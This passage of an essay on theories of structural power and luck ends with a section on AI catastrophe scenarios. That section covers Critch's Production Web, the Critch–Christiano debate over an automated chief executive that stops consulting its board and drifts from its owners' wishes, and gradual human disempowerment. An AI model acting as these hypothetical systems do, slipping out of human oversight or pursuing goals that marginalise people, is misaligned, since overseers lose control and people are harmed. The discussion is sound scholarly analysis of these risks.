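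One of Guzzini's examples of the second kind comes from the European currency crisis of September 1992. Reunification had caused inflation in Germany, and the German central bank responded with high interest rates, which helped trigger a speculative attack on the British pound and the Italian lira. German officials were dealing with a domestic problem, but people in other countries had to cope with the consequences. Guzzini thinks, and Lukes would presumably agree, that theorists should count such effects as power, because theorists who treat them as chance will overlook that the agents could have decided differently.

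Guzzini uses the word "governance" for effects of the third kind and defines it as the capacity of shared practices to produce effects. Politicians can use a national flag to rally people, for example, but they can't control what it means to those people. He argues against stretching "power" to cover everything. If it includes every unforeseen effect of what people do, power becomes the same as action. If it includes every benefit, a free rider counts as powerful, although he depends on other people continuing to provide what he enjoys. If it includes every constraint, it becomes as vague as "social control".

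Guzzini says that his choice of words is only a convention, and that one could follow Foucault and keep "power" for the impersonal part, but he insists that researchers need both concepts. His term "governance" was perhaps an unfortunate choice, since it suggests that somebody governs. He thinks blaming individuals is misplaced in cases of governance, but he also rejects calling the results luck, because that leaves out the daily practices through which people keep such a system going. His position is therefore close to Hayward's about what to study and to Lukes's about what to call it.

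The philosopher Seth Lazar also reserves the word "power" for agents. In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), he says that agents ultimately exercise all power, although he grants that ordinary language arguably allows people to say that structures have power over us. His reason is practical, since theorists can describe what structures do to people's prospects with other concepts, but no other concept captures the relation in which one agent has power over another. He adds that a theory of this relation needs an account of structures, because they often determine who has power over whom. His example is the way American law, policing and criminal justice give white Americans power over black Americans.

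Lazar's own categories make the distinction harder to maintain. He says that an *aggregate*, a set of people with no internal organisation, such as Facebook's users, can have power. The families who left the cities were also an aggregate. If they had power over the people who stayed, Hayward can make most of her argument without attributing power to structures. But the families, like a norm circle, had no way of deciding together how to use that power, so it is not obvious how it differs from the power of a structure.

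He also separates power from responsibility. He suggests that a computing system very likely has power over someone if it can substantially affect them, could do otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control, even if it is neither conscious nor a moral agent. In this chapter he thinks that chatbots based on large language models already qualify. Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, is more cautious and says that people's relations with bots still reduce to relations with those who design or deploy them. If the chapter is right, an agent can have power over people even though blaming it may make no sense. They would then have to ask who could have prevented it from having that power, and this question may have no better answer than the one about the suburban movers.

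Bates's *Re-structuring Power* (2010) criticises, from a realist position, how both Lukes and Hayward understand structure. Bates argues that neither fully shows how power exists in structure and agency at once, so some real cases fit neither framework. One such case may be a landlord who can turn black applicants away because a housing shortage leaves them nowhere else to go. The shortage makes his refusal more harmful, and refusals like his make the shortage harder on black applicants than on other people. Bates wants a realist concept of power to inform strategies that transform such relations rather than only make them more bearable. Here that could mean building enough housing that no landlord's refusal matters much, as well as prosecuting the landlord.

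### How much is about words?

One way to find out is to describe the cases without the word "power". In the housing case, Lukes and Hayward would both say that landlords, officials, mortgage rules and municipal boundaries all limited where black families could live, and that people could change the boundaries. Both would welcome a challenge to exclusionary zoning. *Agency and structure* goes further and calls the divide between agents and structures false, noting that many debates about the "true" nature of power depend on whether writers emphasise agents or structures when they describe it.

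People would still argue about whether the president could have sent troops to New Orleans in time, which is partly a factual question about the law and the army, and about whether a family that moved to a suburb owes anything to the people who stayed, which is a moral question. Neither answer follows from a definition of power. Deciding whether the suburban boundary is a source of power, for example, doesn't settle whether the family should pay higher taxes.

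Definitions can still influence what people ask. *Power and luck* (2012) defends a position that Lukes had set out elsewhere, that every conception of power is normatively loaded, including those that theorists offer as purely analytic. It argues that a narrow definition can close off questions by taking them out of politics. This is awkward for Lukes, because Hayward makes much the same complaint about his definition. He could reply that it leaves her questions open under the heading of structure. She would have some evidence against this reply only if researchers who adopt his definition stopped asking those questions.

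The clearest practical difference arises when an institution will act only after someone has found a culprit. Hayward says that the Supreme Court under Earl Warren allowed a remedy for discrimination where people could show a pattern of discriminatory effects, but that under his successors it required proof that a public agent intended to discriminate. Under the later rule, a black family shut out of the suburbs in 2008 might have had no case, because the officials who meant to keep such families out had left the government decades before. Lukes's concept doesn't support that rule, since for him agents can have power over people without intending the effect.

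## Power, luck and what people cannot do together

A suburban homeowner may get the ban on apartments she wants without ever contacting the zoning official. Abizadeh would say that she has structural power, while Barry and Dowding would say that she is lucky. Calling her lucky is part of a wider individualist strategy. Barry and Dowding grant that some social positions bring steady advantages, but deny that this gives power to the structures or to everyone who benefits from them.

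### Winning without making a difference

In 1980 Barry asked whether it is better to be powerful or lucky. He defined *luck* as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and *decisiveness* as the amount by which trying raises that probability. Adding the two gives *success*, the probability of getting what you want if you do try:

success = luck + decisiveness

Suppose you and two other people decide by majority vote, and each of the others votes as you do with probability q, independently of the other. Klößner and Schmidtchen (2013), in *The Geometry of the State Space, Correlated Voting of Independent Voters*, count a voter as lucky if she gets the result she voted for although her vote wasn't decisive. You are lucky when both of the others vote as you do, which has probability q². Your vote is decisive when they split, which has probability 2q(1 − q).

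If q is 0.5, your luck is 0.25, your decisiveness 0.5 and your success 0.75. If q is 0.9, the figures are 0.81, 0.18 and 0.99. You then lose only one vote in a hundred, but your vote decides fewer than one in five. The split between luck and decisiveness depends on what counts as not trying. If you abstained instead of voting the other way, and a coin settled ties, your luck at q = 0.9 would be 0.9 and your decisiveness only 0.09.

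For Barry, someone has more power the more opposition she can overcome, which is different from being decisive on a particular occasion. On this view, your power is the same whether the others agree with you half the time or nearly always, because the voting rule is the same. The Banzhaf index, a common measure of voting power, reflects this. It treats every combination of votes as equally likely, so it gives you 0.5 whatever the others think.

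On that assumption, success always equals (1 + decisiveness)/2, and some theorists concluded that the two were the same quantity on different scales. *Success versus decisiveness* (2004) proves that this relation holds for every voting rule only if all combinations of votes are equally likely. In the example with q = 0.9, the relation would give a success of 0.59 instead of 0.99. Barry's equation, by contrast, holds for any rule and any pattern of votes.

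The difference matters when someone loses power. Suppose you lose your seat to a newcomer who also agrees with you with probability q. If q is 0.5, your chance of getting your way falls from 0.75 to 0.5, which is what any bystander could expect. If q is 0.9, it falls only from 0.99 to 0.972. You no longer have any influence on the committee, but you would hardly notice from its decisions unless the others stopped agreeing with you. Klößner and Schmidtchen find more generally that people without a vote do better than chance when votes are positively correlated, and that they do best when those with votes decide by simple majority.

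### Luck that comes with a position

A voting rule can give all members equal power and still favour some of them. Suppose a committee of three can change things only by a unanimous vote, and every combination of votes is equally likely. Under the probabilities in *Success versus decisiveness*, a member who wants a change gets it a quarter of the time, and a member who opposes it always wins. Each is decisive only when the other two vote yes, which is also a quarter of the time. Subtracting the chance of being decisive from the chance of winning gives the opponent a luck of 0.75 and the supporter none. Members who prefer the status quo will keep winning more often for as long as the rule lasts.

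Dowding calls this kind of advantage systematic luck, and in *Rational Choice and Political Power* he applies the idea to whole societies. He distinguishes *outcome power*, an actor's ability to bring about or help bring about outcomes, from *social power*, the ability to do so by deliberately changing other people's incentives. People have social power because of the resources they bring to a bargain, such as money, votes, information or a reputation. A mill owner uses social power when he offers his weavers a bonus or threatens to close the mill.

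Since agents hold these resources, Dowding thinks it is a mistake to move from mapping the structure of power to saying that structures have power. He considers the term "structural power" redundant. He measures an actor's power by how likely she is to get what she wants if she acts, across all the possible worlds that differ from ours only in what everybody else wants. On this measure, her power stays the same if her allies change their minds, although she becomes less lucky.

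Capitalists are Dowding's main example of systematic luck. He relies on the political scientist Adam Przeworski's argument that elections and short time horizons prevent any government from moving to a socialist economy. A party that tried would presumably face an election before voters saw the benefits. Owners can therefore keep their property without asking anybody to protect it. Property developers are in a similar position in towns where most residents also want growth.

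Dowding accepts that capitalists may be powerful as well as lucky, and he proposes a test. If they are only lucky, they will be unable to respond when somebody challenges their interests. The test is sensible but hard to apply, because politicians who expect a response may never make the challenge. Dowding himself mentions this fear as one reason why capitalists don't need to intervene. For example, thirty years without a wealth tax could mean that the rich were lucky or that every finance minister was afraid of them.

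### When nobody is in the way

The other half of Dowding's account explains why people lack power. He warns against the *blame fallacy*, the belief that if some people are powerless, other people must be stopping them from getting what they want. Steinbeck's tenants commit it when they assume that someone must have taken their land. Dowding thinks the usual cause of powerlessness is a *collective action problem*, in which people would all gain by acting together but each does better by leaving the work to others.

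Suppose a thousand weavers would each gain $100 from a law limiting working hours. Joining the campaign costs a weaver $20 in time and lost wages and raises the chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point. If they all join, the law passes and each is $80 better off. But each weaver, deciding for herself, would pay $20 for an expected gain of ten cents, so they all stay at home.

Now suppose the law would cost five mill owners $20,000 each, and any one of them could halve its chance of passing by spending $5,000 on a lobbyist. If the law would otherwise pass, an owner who hires the lobbyist expects to save $10,000, so he pays without needing help from the other four. The weavers and the owners have the same total amount at stake. Dowding argues that groups differ in their ability to mobilise because of their own characteristics, even when nobody is obstructing them.

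A group can also lose its ability to act together without anyone trying to take it away. Weavers who live on one street can see who joins a strike and shame those who don't. If the town grows and they each move to different villages for lower rent, this becomes harder and the threat of a strike weakens.

Dowding shows how large such problems can become by discussing Gary, Indiana, where US Steel, the town's main employer, polluted the air. The residents may well have thought that they would lose jobs if they demanded clean air. Dowding says they needed pollution controls throughout the United States, so that no town would be at a disadvantage. If American steel then suffered from foreign competition, they would need controls throughout the world. Each wider solution requires more people to cooperate and leaves the residents of Gary with less influence.

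### Luck with a history

Lukes and LaDawn Haglund replied to Dowding in *Power and Luck*. They accept that a single match between someone's interests and what happens can be luck, as when she wins a lottery. But they argue that if the two match year after year, something must be causing the match. They also separate a person's luck in having a position from the reasons the position exists. For example, someone can be lucky to be born to a mill owner, even though it is no accident that there are mill owners.

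They add that calling the advantage "luck" doesn't explain it, since appealing to chance or destiny is a way of avoiding explanation. This is slightly unfair to Dowding, who says he means something closer to fortune than to chance. He also explains the advantage, using Przeworski's account of elections, and calls the result "systematic luck".

Lukes and Haglund's objection about capitalists is stronger. Governments depend on investment to win elections, so owners who invest less when they expect higher taxes constrain politicians simply by running their businesses. Dowding is looking for political action, so he sees these owners as getting what they want without acting, whereas Lukes and Haglund see them as acting every day, with large political effects that they may never think about. Since investors together could change what the government does, calling them merely lucky seems wrong even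 by Barry's standard. But a single small investor may be merely lucky, since he is in much the same position as Abizadeh's immobile business owner.

Lukes and Haglund make a similar objection about collective action. American law does little to protect workers from being fired for organising, companies can usually hold out longer than strikers, and President Reagan broke the air traffic controllers' strike in the early 1980s. All three make joining a union riskier, so finding that workers have a collective action problem does not show that other people's power is irrelevant to it.

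But firing organisers and breaking strikes deliberately change other people's incentives, so Dowding's concept of social power already covers them. These cases give him a reason to look beyond the weaker group's own characteristics, but not to change his definitions. Another of their examples is harder for him. In the American South, racist attitudes kept white strikers from joining black workers against mining companies. The companies gained from this division whether or not they did anything to encourage it.

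Lukes and Haglund also think Dowding's method focuses too much on a single moment. They cite John Gaventa's study of mine owners and miners in the Appalachians, where the owners first won open conflicts, then controlled which issues came up, and finally the miners acquiesced. A researcher who arrived at the last stage would find miners who didn't organise and owners who didn't have to act. Dowding's description would fit everything she saw, even though the owners' past power was a source of the miners' present weakness. Dowding can call the current owners lucky without denying this, but a researcher who stopped there would miss how they came to be lucky.

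The two authors also point out that Scandinavian countries distribute income and welfare differently from other capitalist countries, so the power of capitalists depends on political choices. That is a good reason not to think of this power as inevitable. It doesn't decide between the two theories, because Dowding could reply that Scandinavian workers were better at solving their collective action problems.

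### Dowding's answers

In *Agency and structure*, Dowding argues that structural and agent-based accounts of the same events can both be true. Which one people use depends on what they are asking, whom they want to hold responsible, and what they want to change. He concedes that attributions of power therefore depend partly on values, but maintains that they can still be objective. So a historian who says the miners faced a collective action problem and a union organiser who says the owners crushed the union could both be right about the same valley.

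Dowding returned to the dispute in *Individually lucky, collectively powerful* (2021), which answers commentators, including Lukes, on the reissue of *Rational Choice and Political Power*. By then the two were discussing cases of bias, such as people trusting a male mechanic over a female engineer because he is a man. Dowding regards this as the mechanic's luck, which the mechanic may then use as a source of power. Lukes objects that this view overlooks how such advantages persist. When patients assume that a white intern is the doctor and that a black colleague isn't, they help to perpetuate a prejudice, and Lukes considers this an exercise of power.

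Dowding agrees that people exercise power when they use an existing prejudice as a resource to gain an advantage over its victims. But he denies that people who unconsciously repeat a prejudice, even if they deserve blame, necessarily have power over its victims. He thinks this view leaves out the victims' ability to fight back. His reason isn't very convincing if, as in Giddens's dialectic of control, people subject to power always keep some means of resisting it.

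Dowding also suggests that, to avoid arguing about the word "power", anyone who dislikes his definition can give her own concept a subscript and treat his analysis as being about "power" in Dowding's sense. Lukes seems half inclined to accept, since he wonders how far the two of them really disagree and says that the dispute is about how to describe and understand the world, not about how it works. Their views on responsibility are closer than their vocabularies suggest. In another book, Dowding argues that levels of homelessness or gambling depend on the incentives people face, and that we should look mainly to the governments that set those incentives when assigning responsibility.

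### Permanent minorities

Dowding's distinction between power and luck is hardest to accept when the same people are unlucky in every vote. Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, imagine a place where 2,000,001 white voters and 1,000,000 black voters regularly vote on whether to keep white supremacy. Every white voter votes for it and every black voter votes against it. Nobody's vote is ever decisive, so by that measure everyone has the same power. A follower of Barry and Dowding would say that each black voter is unlucky but no less powerful than each white voter.

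Abizadeh disagrees. He thinks a voter has more power if other people are reliably disposed to vote the same way, even if the voter has no influence over them. He calls this the "power of numbers". He also gives partial credit to voters on the winning side whose votes were not decisive.

Ingham and Kolodny reply that if one white voter changed his vote, the other two million would still vote for white supremacy, so he would lose just as a black voter does. To get a different answer, Abizadeh would have to suppose that whatever changed this voter's mind also changed everyone else's. Ingham and Kolodny object that this kind of reasoning attributes power to people who clearly have none. They imagine a man who prays for rain only on mornings when the forecast predicts it. By this reasoning he has power over the rain, because if he had prayed on a dry morning, the forecast would have predicted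 rain and it would probably have rained.

If they are right, the black voters' disadvantage doesn't consist in each of them having less voting power than each white voter. But the white voters as a group can always determine the outcome and the black voters as a group never can, even if neither group is organised. A theorist who compared the voters one at a time would miss this.

### Cohen's locked room

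The philosopher G. A. Cohen invented a case in which a group cannot do what any of its members can do. Ten people are in a locked room with a heavy key. Any of them can pick up the key, open the door and leave, but a gaoler's device shuts the door after one person has gone through, and nobody left inside can open it again. Nobody leaves. Cohen says that each prisoner is free to leave, because nobody is stopping her, but that the prisoners are collectively unfree, because each one's freedom depends on the others not using theirs.

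Cohen was answering people who defend capitalism by saying that any worker can leave the working class if she tries hard enough. Even if that is true of each worker, he replied, it is not true of all of them together, so they are "an imprisoned class". The example of the single tractor job, which thirteen families could not all have, has the same form.

Andreas Schmidt, in *Does collective unfreedom matter?* (2020), states the puzzle by comparing Cohen's room with one whose door stays open. In both rooms, each prisoner can leave. If a person is free to do whatever nobody prevents her from doing, and a group's freedom is the sum of its members' freedom, the two groups seem equally free. Hardly anyone would accept that conclusion, but avoiding it requires rejecting one of the two assumptions.

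Cohen's own answer keeps the ordinary idea of individual freedom and adds collective unfreedom as a further fact. Schmidt objects that everyone belongs to countless groups, such as the people who share their surname, and that a theorist who counts collective unfreedom has to say which of these groups matter. The philosopher Frank Hindriks objects instead that only groups able to make decisions can be free or unfree, and ten strangers in a room are not such a group. But someone who sides with Cohen could give up the word "unfree" and still insist that the ten cannot all get out, whether or not they can decide anything together.

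Individualists try to explain the difference between the rooms by each prisoner's situation. One proposal is that a person is free to do something only if everyone could do it at once. John Gray's example of a telephone system shows that this is too strict. The lines would fail if every subscriber called at the same moment, but nobody thinks this makes the subscribers unfree.

Matthew Kramer's theory offers a better answer. Each prisoner in Cohen's room individually lacks the option of leaving without trapping the others, an option most people would value highly. Schmidt tests this with a variation in which you are innocent and the other nine prisoners have been justly convicted. You would do nothing wrong by leaving, because they would then serve the sentences they deserve. But you have to wait two hours before you may go, and if any of them leaves first, you will stay there for life. Kramer's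 theory misses what is bad about those two hours.

Schmidt thinks they are bad because they involve domination. Drawing on Pettit's republican theory of freedom, he says that a person is less free if others have uncontrolled power to interfere with her, even if they never use it. In Cohen's room, each prisoner could lock up all the others for good by walking through the door. Each could protect herself by leaving first, but that would trap the other nine. Telephone subscribers have no comparable power over one another, because no single caller can block the rest.

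This analysis seems right about the room, but Schmidt admits that it doesn't apply directly to workers. A worker who opens a shop rarely prevents the others from doing the same, and employers dominate workers more than fellow workers do. So he describes their lack of freedom differently. To move up, a worker may have to take on debt and give up things that a richer person keeps. She also depends on university admissions officers, scholarship funds and employers whose decisions she can't control.

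These are all facts about individual workers, but they leave out the limit Cohen pointed to on how many can leave. Suppose a thousand workers have five hundred ways out. One worker's departure leaves 499 openings for the others, so no worker dominates the rest. Even if the admissions officers are scrupulously fair, half of the workers will have to stay.

An individualist can capture this limit by including in each person's situation what would happen if other people acted differently. If all the workers tried to leave, each would have on average a 50 per cent chance of succeeding. Ian Carter's measure of freedom already takes account of how likely people are to have their options. Dowding's definition of power can also capture the limit, because it covers worlds in which other people want different things. Suppose that each of the other nine prisoners in Cohen's room is equally likely to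 want to leave or to stay, and that everyone who wants to leave has an equal chance of reaching the door first. A prisoner who tries to leave succeeds with probability (1 − 1/2¹⁰)/5, or about 0.2, compared with 1 in the room whose door stays open.

So the group's inability reduces to facts about individuals, provided that these include what each could do if the others also tried. If we recorded only what each prisoner could do while the others stayed where they were, we would find no difference between the rooms. The individualist also has to mention the door, because nothing about the prisoners explains why the probability is 0.2 rather than 1.

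In Cohen's example, a gaoler could remove the device on the door. If we replace the door with a natural tunnel that will collapse after one person has crawled through, the prisoners' chances stay the same, but nobody could let them all out. Schmidt would still say that the prisoners dominate one another, and he would probably be right. But if they all promised never to use the tunnel and kept that promise, none of them would get out.

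## AI scenarios in which no one takes power from people

Most accounts of catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) include someone in a position like that of the gaoler in Cohen's locked room. Either people use an AI system to attack others, or a system pursuing goals its makers didn't intend seizes control from them. Some researchers have described a different catastrophe, in which people lose control of their economies and governments although nobody set out to take it. In trying to explain how this could happen, they have reopened much of the dispute between individualists and their critics.

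### The Production Web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch told several stories in which AI technology leads to human extinction without any single person or machine being the cause. He finds a *robust agent-agnostic process* in each story, and he explains the term with a group of people walking to a restaurant. The walk is *robust* because if one of them wanders off, the rest keep going and she hurries to catch up. It is *agent-agnostic* because it hardly matters which people walk in front and choose the route. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to talk the whole group out of going.

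The eviction of Steinbeck's tenants was agent-agnostic with respect to drivers, since another man would have driven the tractor. Likewise, Jackson and Pettit's flask would almost certainly have cracked even if any one molecule had been missing. But Critch also expects a robust process to contain a *control loop*, feedback that brings it back on course after a disturbance. Competition could work like this. A company that is slow to automate loses customers to companies that have automated, so the economy keeps automating even if many managers hesitate.

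Critch advises against treating such a process as an agent. On this view, the process could cause people to lose power but could not hold power itself. Critch credits earlier writers with similar ideas, including the blogger Scott Alexander, who in 2016 imagined an "ascended economy" of companies that trade with one another without people.

Critch's main story, the Production Web, begins when technology companies sell software that analyses a firm's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can direct their staff without them. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind, so it spreads to nearly every industry. It also does the jobs of some chief executives. The most automated companies make deals fastest, and together they come to supply everything they need, including raw materials, electricity and robots that can build almost anything. One of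 them develops software that can do engineering, such as improving the management software. Within a few years most of these companies have retired all their human workers on generous packages.

People get plenty of cheap goods. Human-run banks are too slow for the companies, which switch to digital currencies and leave auditors without a paper trail. Even worried board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Lawyers can hardly show harm, because antitrust policy is based on consumer welfare and consumers seem to be doing well. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, people depend too much on the companies' factories to shut them down. The companies eventually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

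Critch then changes who does what, but every variant ends in human extinction. In one, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate themselves and regulators demand detailed reports, but some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries have to follow or decline. In the fastest, which takes a year or two, independent programs trade in a digital currency, and one of them gives away so many houses that hardly anyone objects.

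But Critch wrote the endings, so the repetition shows only that the outcome needn't depend on one sequence of steps, not that competition would actually produce it. One reader, who asks everyone they mentor to study the post, still thinks it assumes too much efficiency. Large companies can survive inefficiently for a long time, and customers may turn against automation.

Who carries out a step can also matter. In another of Critch's stories, two countries deter each other by threatening total retaliation, until a detection system malfunctions. In one version the system retaliates automatically, and in the other it sends a false alarm to a team of people who have orders to retaliate, and they do. Critch sees the same process in both. But an officer can disbelieve an alarm or disobey an order, so a country that replaces its officers with software may make war more likely even if it gives the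 software the same instructions.

### Two explanations and two remedies

Critch offers two explanations of how the Production Web destroys humanity. The *agent-focused* explanation is that many agents did it together, each playing a significant role but none being primarily responsible. The *agent-agnostic* explanation is that competitive pressure to produce more led to processes that gradually excluded people from control and eventually drove them extinct. He thinks the two explanations are compatible, just as chemical and biological descriptions of the human body are.

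The explanations suggest different remedies. Someone who focuses on agents might try to ensure that all of them, including AI systems, strongly prefer not to marginalise people, while someone who focuses on the process might try to reduce competitive pressure and introduce more cooperative ways for companies to interact. Critch thinks both remedies are valuable and arguably necessary, though he says researchers still need to work out how much pressure is tolerable in any given industry.

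In a hypothetical example, two companies each earn $10 million a year while their human managers check the software's decisions. If only one company drops the checks, it earns $12 million and the other earns $5 million. If both drop them, each earns $8 million. Each company earns more by dropping the checks whatever its rival does, so both drop them and end up with $8 million.

If both boards valued the checks at more than $3 million a year, they would both keep them. A fine of more than $3 million for dropping the checks would have the same effect. But if only one board cared that much, it would earn $5 million a year while its rival earned $12 million, and it might not survive. So changing preferences works only if it reaches nearly every company, including those that don't exist yet, whereas a fine also works on boards that don't care about the checks. An individualist can accept all of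 this, since the example includes only companies and their payoffs. But the checks disappeared because of how the payoffs were arranged, since neither board was unusual.

### Would aligned companies turn on their owners?

Several researchers who replied to Critch thought he had described a familiar problem under a new name. AI researchers call a system *aligned* if it does what the people it works for want. Vanessa Kosoy said the management software in the story was not aligned with its users. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked how owners could lose everything if their companies' systems were aligned with them. He argued that an aligned company would automate, trade and expand as fast as any other, but would still let its shareholders decide what to do with the proceeds. If food or oxygen ran short, its software would work as hard to secure them as other software worked to secure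 electricity. An aligned automated chief executive would explain to the board where things were heading.

Critch replied that Christiano was treating alignment as all or nothing, when it comes in degrees. Small shortfalls can compound, since 1 multiplied by itself a million times is still 1, but 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. He imagined an automated chief executive that at first consults its board regularly. The board finds that these meetings slow the company down, so it tells the system to act without them, perhaps after the system has warned that it will then follow the board's wishes less closely. Every company's board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, partly because antitrust law discourages it.

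Christiano answered that a system that satisfies its owners with each decision while drifting away from what they really want is a standard example of misalignment. Both men accept that the board's instructions lead to results it doesn't want, so this part of the dispute is mostly about whether to call that a failure of the software or of the boards' bargaining.

They also disagreed about the factual question of how much it would cost a company to keep serving people. Christiano thought it would cost very little. If everyone's investments double in each period, and most people reinvest 99 per cent of their wealth while one woman reinvests 95 per cent and spends the rest, then after fourteen periods the economy is about 14,000 times larger. Her share of it has fallen to 56 per cent of its original size, but she is about 8,000 times richer. Christiano used the same savings rates and estimated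 that her share would fall by about half while the economy grew ten-thousandfold.

Critch agreed that supporting people would cost little in the long run, but worried that early on, a business culture focused only on growth might gain a modest lead and competitors might copy it to keep up. Christiano asked why that culture would get ahead, since people who care about human flourishing can invest too. Critch suggested that groups with simple, uniform goals might cooperate more easily. Christiano objected that the companies in the story were competing with one another and had no reason to share their advantages, and the two didn't settle the question.

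Carl Shulman thought governments would step in, because the United States, its allies and China produce a large part of the world's output and regulate companies for much less serious reasons than human extinction. He argued that honest AI advisers would warn these governments in time, and that the governments were few enough to strike a bargain. He conceded that the United States and China might still knowingly take enormous risks, but thought they probably wouldn't. Critch put the chance of a race to the bottom that ends in human extinction at 10 per cent or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single power at no more than about 3 per cent. These were personal estimates, and he said both had fallen over the previous three years.

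Even if Christiano is right, his objection mainly shows that owners would be protected. A company could be perfectly aligned with its shareholders and still have no reason to look after a former employee who owns no shares. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that shareholders may suffer too, for example when a company raises its share price by polluting the air they breathe.

### When institutions stop needing people

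*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains how people could lose control even if every AI system did roughly what its users asked. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately influence them, by voting, striking or refusing to buy a product, but more because these institutions have always needed human labour and thought. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived in a society without it.

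Kulveit and colleagues cite Giddens for the claim that people influence large social systems, which in turn shape people's future. His dialectic of control is even closer to their argument. A mill owner, for example, had a reason to treat a weaver well because replacing her would cost him money. Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to nearly all human work.

In the United States, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, and workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century. So people earn most of their money by working, and companies make things that they want to buy. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, and left people to do more complex work. AI may be able to do the complex work too. Companies would have strong reasons to use it, because their rivals will, because copying software is cheaper than training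 people, and because companies don't have to pay payroll taxes on software or follow workplace safety rules for it. Workers who expect to be replaced may not train, which makes their replacement more likely.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* from *absolute* disempowerment. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and workers receive 60. If output grows to 1,000 units and the workers' share falls to 6 per cent, they still receive 60 units. They can buy as much as before if prices stay the same, but companies have much less reason to produce what workers want. Workers' power would fall sharply by Coleman's measure, which tracks shares. The loss becomes absolute if the automated sector also bids up the price of land and energy until workers can't afford food or heating.

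People might not see their loss of power coming. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise during the early stages of automation and then collapse before it is complete. Owning capital may not be enough to protect people either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who started the industrial revolution in a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

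Their account of culture assumes that beliefs and practices spread through people. A belief that ruins the communities that hold it will usually die out with them, which limits how harmful it can be. If AI systems can create and spread ideas by themselves, this limit weakens. Their small example is "Sydney", an emotionally volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and newspapers reported on them, so descriptions of Sydney entered the training data of later AI models. A few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in a model from a different company. The pattern spread partly through machines, though people did most of the spreading because they found it interesting.

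States depend on people for taxes, administration and defence. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can use discretion when a rule produces absurd results. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies and uses automated police would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to *rentier states*, which live on income from resources such as oil and can more easily ignore their citizens because they don't need to tax them.

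These losses could reinforce one another. People who lose their wages may ask the government to support them out of taxes on AI companies. That would ease their economic loss but worsen their political one, because they would depend on the government for income while it no longer depended on them for revenue. Companies that profit from automation can also use the money to lobby against limits on it and to persuade the public to accept it. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the tobacco industry, which influenced government policy and public attitudes for decades.

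Dependence on people's labour doesn't guarantee that an institution will treat them well, however. Slave owners depended completely on the people they enslaved, and Steinbeck's landowners needed their tenants for years without making them secure. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that societies have committed terrible crimes while relying on people. They argue only that such societies retained some human influence and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. This is a weaker guarantee than their term "alignment" suggests, and it doesn't protect people who die before the collapse. Many people who don't work, such as young children and pensioners, are also protected. Their protection may come from relatives who work and vote, or from moral convictions that would outlast the need for labour. The size of the danger depends partly on which explanation is right.

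In this scenario nobody has to plan the overall loss. Individuals and organisations follow their own incentives, and those who resist eventually lose their places to those who don't. But many steps involve ordinary power over people, as when a company lobbies for a weaker law or a government predicts and prevents a protest. Someone or something may also still hold power at the end. The researchers raise the possibility that it will pass to AI systems, some of which may in effect own themselves, and contrast this with the usual worry that a small group of people will end up with it.

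The automated companies in Critch's Production Web may count as agents, as a board of directors does, provided they could act otherwise. People would then live under agents with enormous power over them, although no agent had directed the process that led to this.

### Who would resist?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios underestimate people. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who has argued that smaller harms from AI could accumulate until society collapses. In his view, they rely too much on technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and society adjusts to it. He says they describe only reinforcing feedback, in which each loss makes the next more likely, and ignore feedback that would slow the process.

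His first example of what they omit is interpretation, meaning how people understand what is happening to them. Depositors who wrongly believe that a bank is failing may cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, public reaction to AI depends on whom people blame for their troubles as well as on AI's measurable effects. Workers who blame AI for layoffs may campaign against it even if bad management was the real cause.

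These beliefs can also lead to organised action. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers have gone on strike over AI, others have tried to corrupt training data, and a few people have gone on hunger strike against AI development. Many of the workers that AI threatens are highly skilled, so Jedlička thinks they may be better able to organise than earlier generations. He also expects responses to vary between countries. The European Union's tradition of social protection might absorb some of the shock, while the Chinese government has more control over how companies use AI.

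Whether resistance would change the outcome depends on how strong it is. If automation displaced 1 per cent of all workers in its first year, and 10 per cent more workers each year than the year before, everyone would lose their job in just over 25 years. If resistance reduced displacement by a further 5 per cent each year, displacement would grow by only 4.5 per cent a year, and it would take about 39 years. If the yearly reduction were 15 per cent, displacement would shrink every year, and the total would never exceed about 15 per cent of workers. So Jedlička is right that leaving out negative feedback could change the whole forecast, but weak feedback would only delay the same result.

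His historical examples show that resistance is likely, but not that it succeeds. He says that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and power looms replaced the handweavers anyway. He also accepts that governments might suppress a revolt and strengthen the existing order, or that events could roughly follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupts them.

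He is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They discuss strikes, boycotts, regulation and protest, and explain why each might become less effective. An employer who can easily hire AI workers has less to fear from a strike, and a government with advanced surveillance may be able to stop a protest before it starts. Their argument includes negative feedback, which they expect to weaken over time. They also propose taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of important decisions and limiting what AI systems may own, though they admit nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the process.

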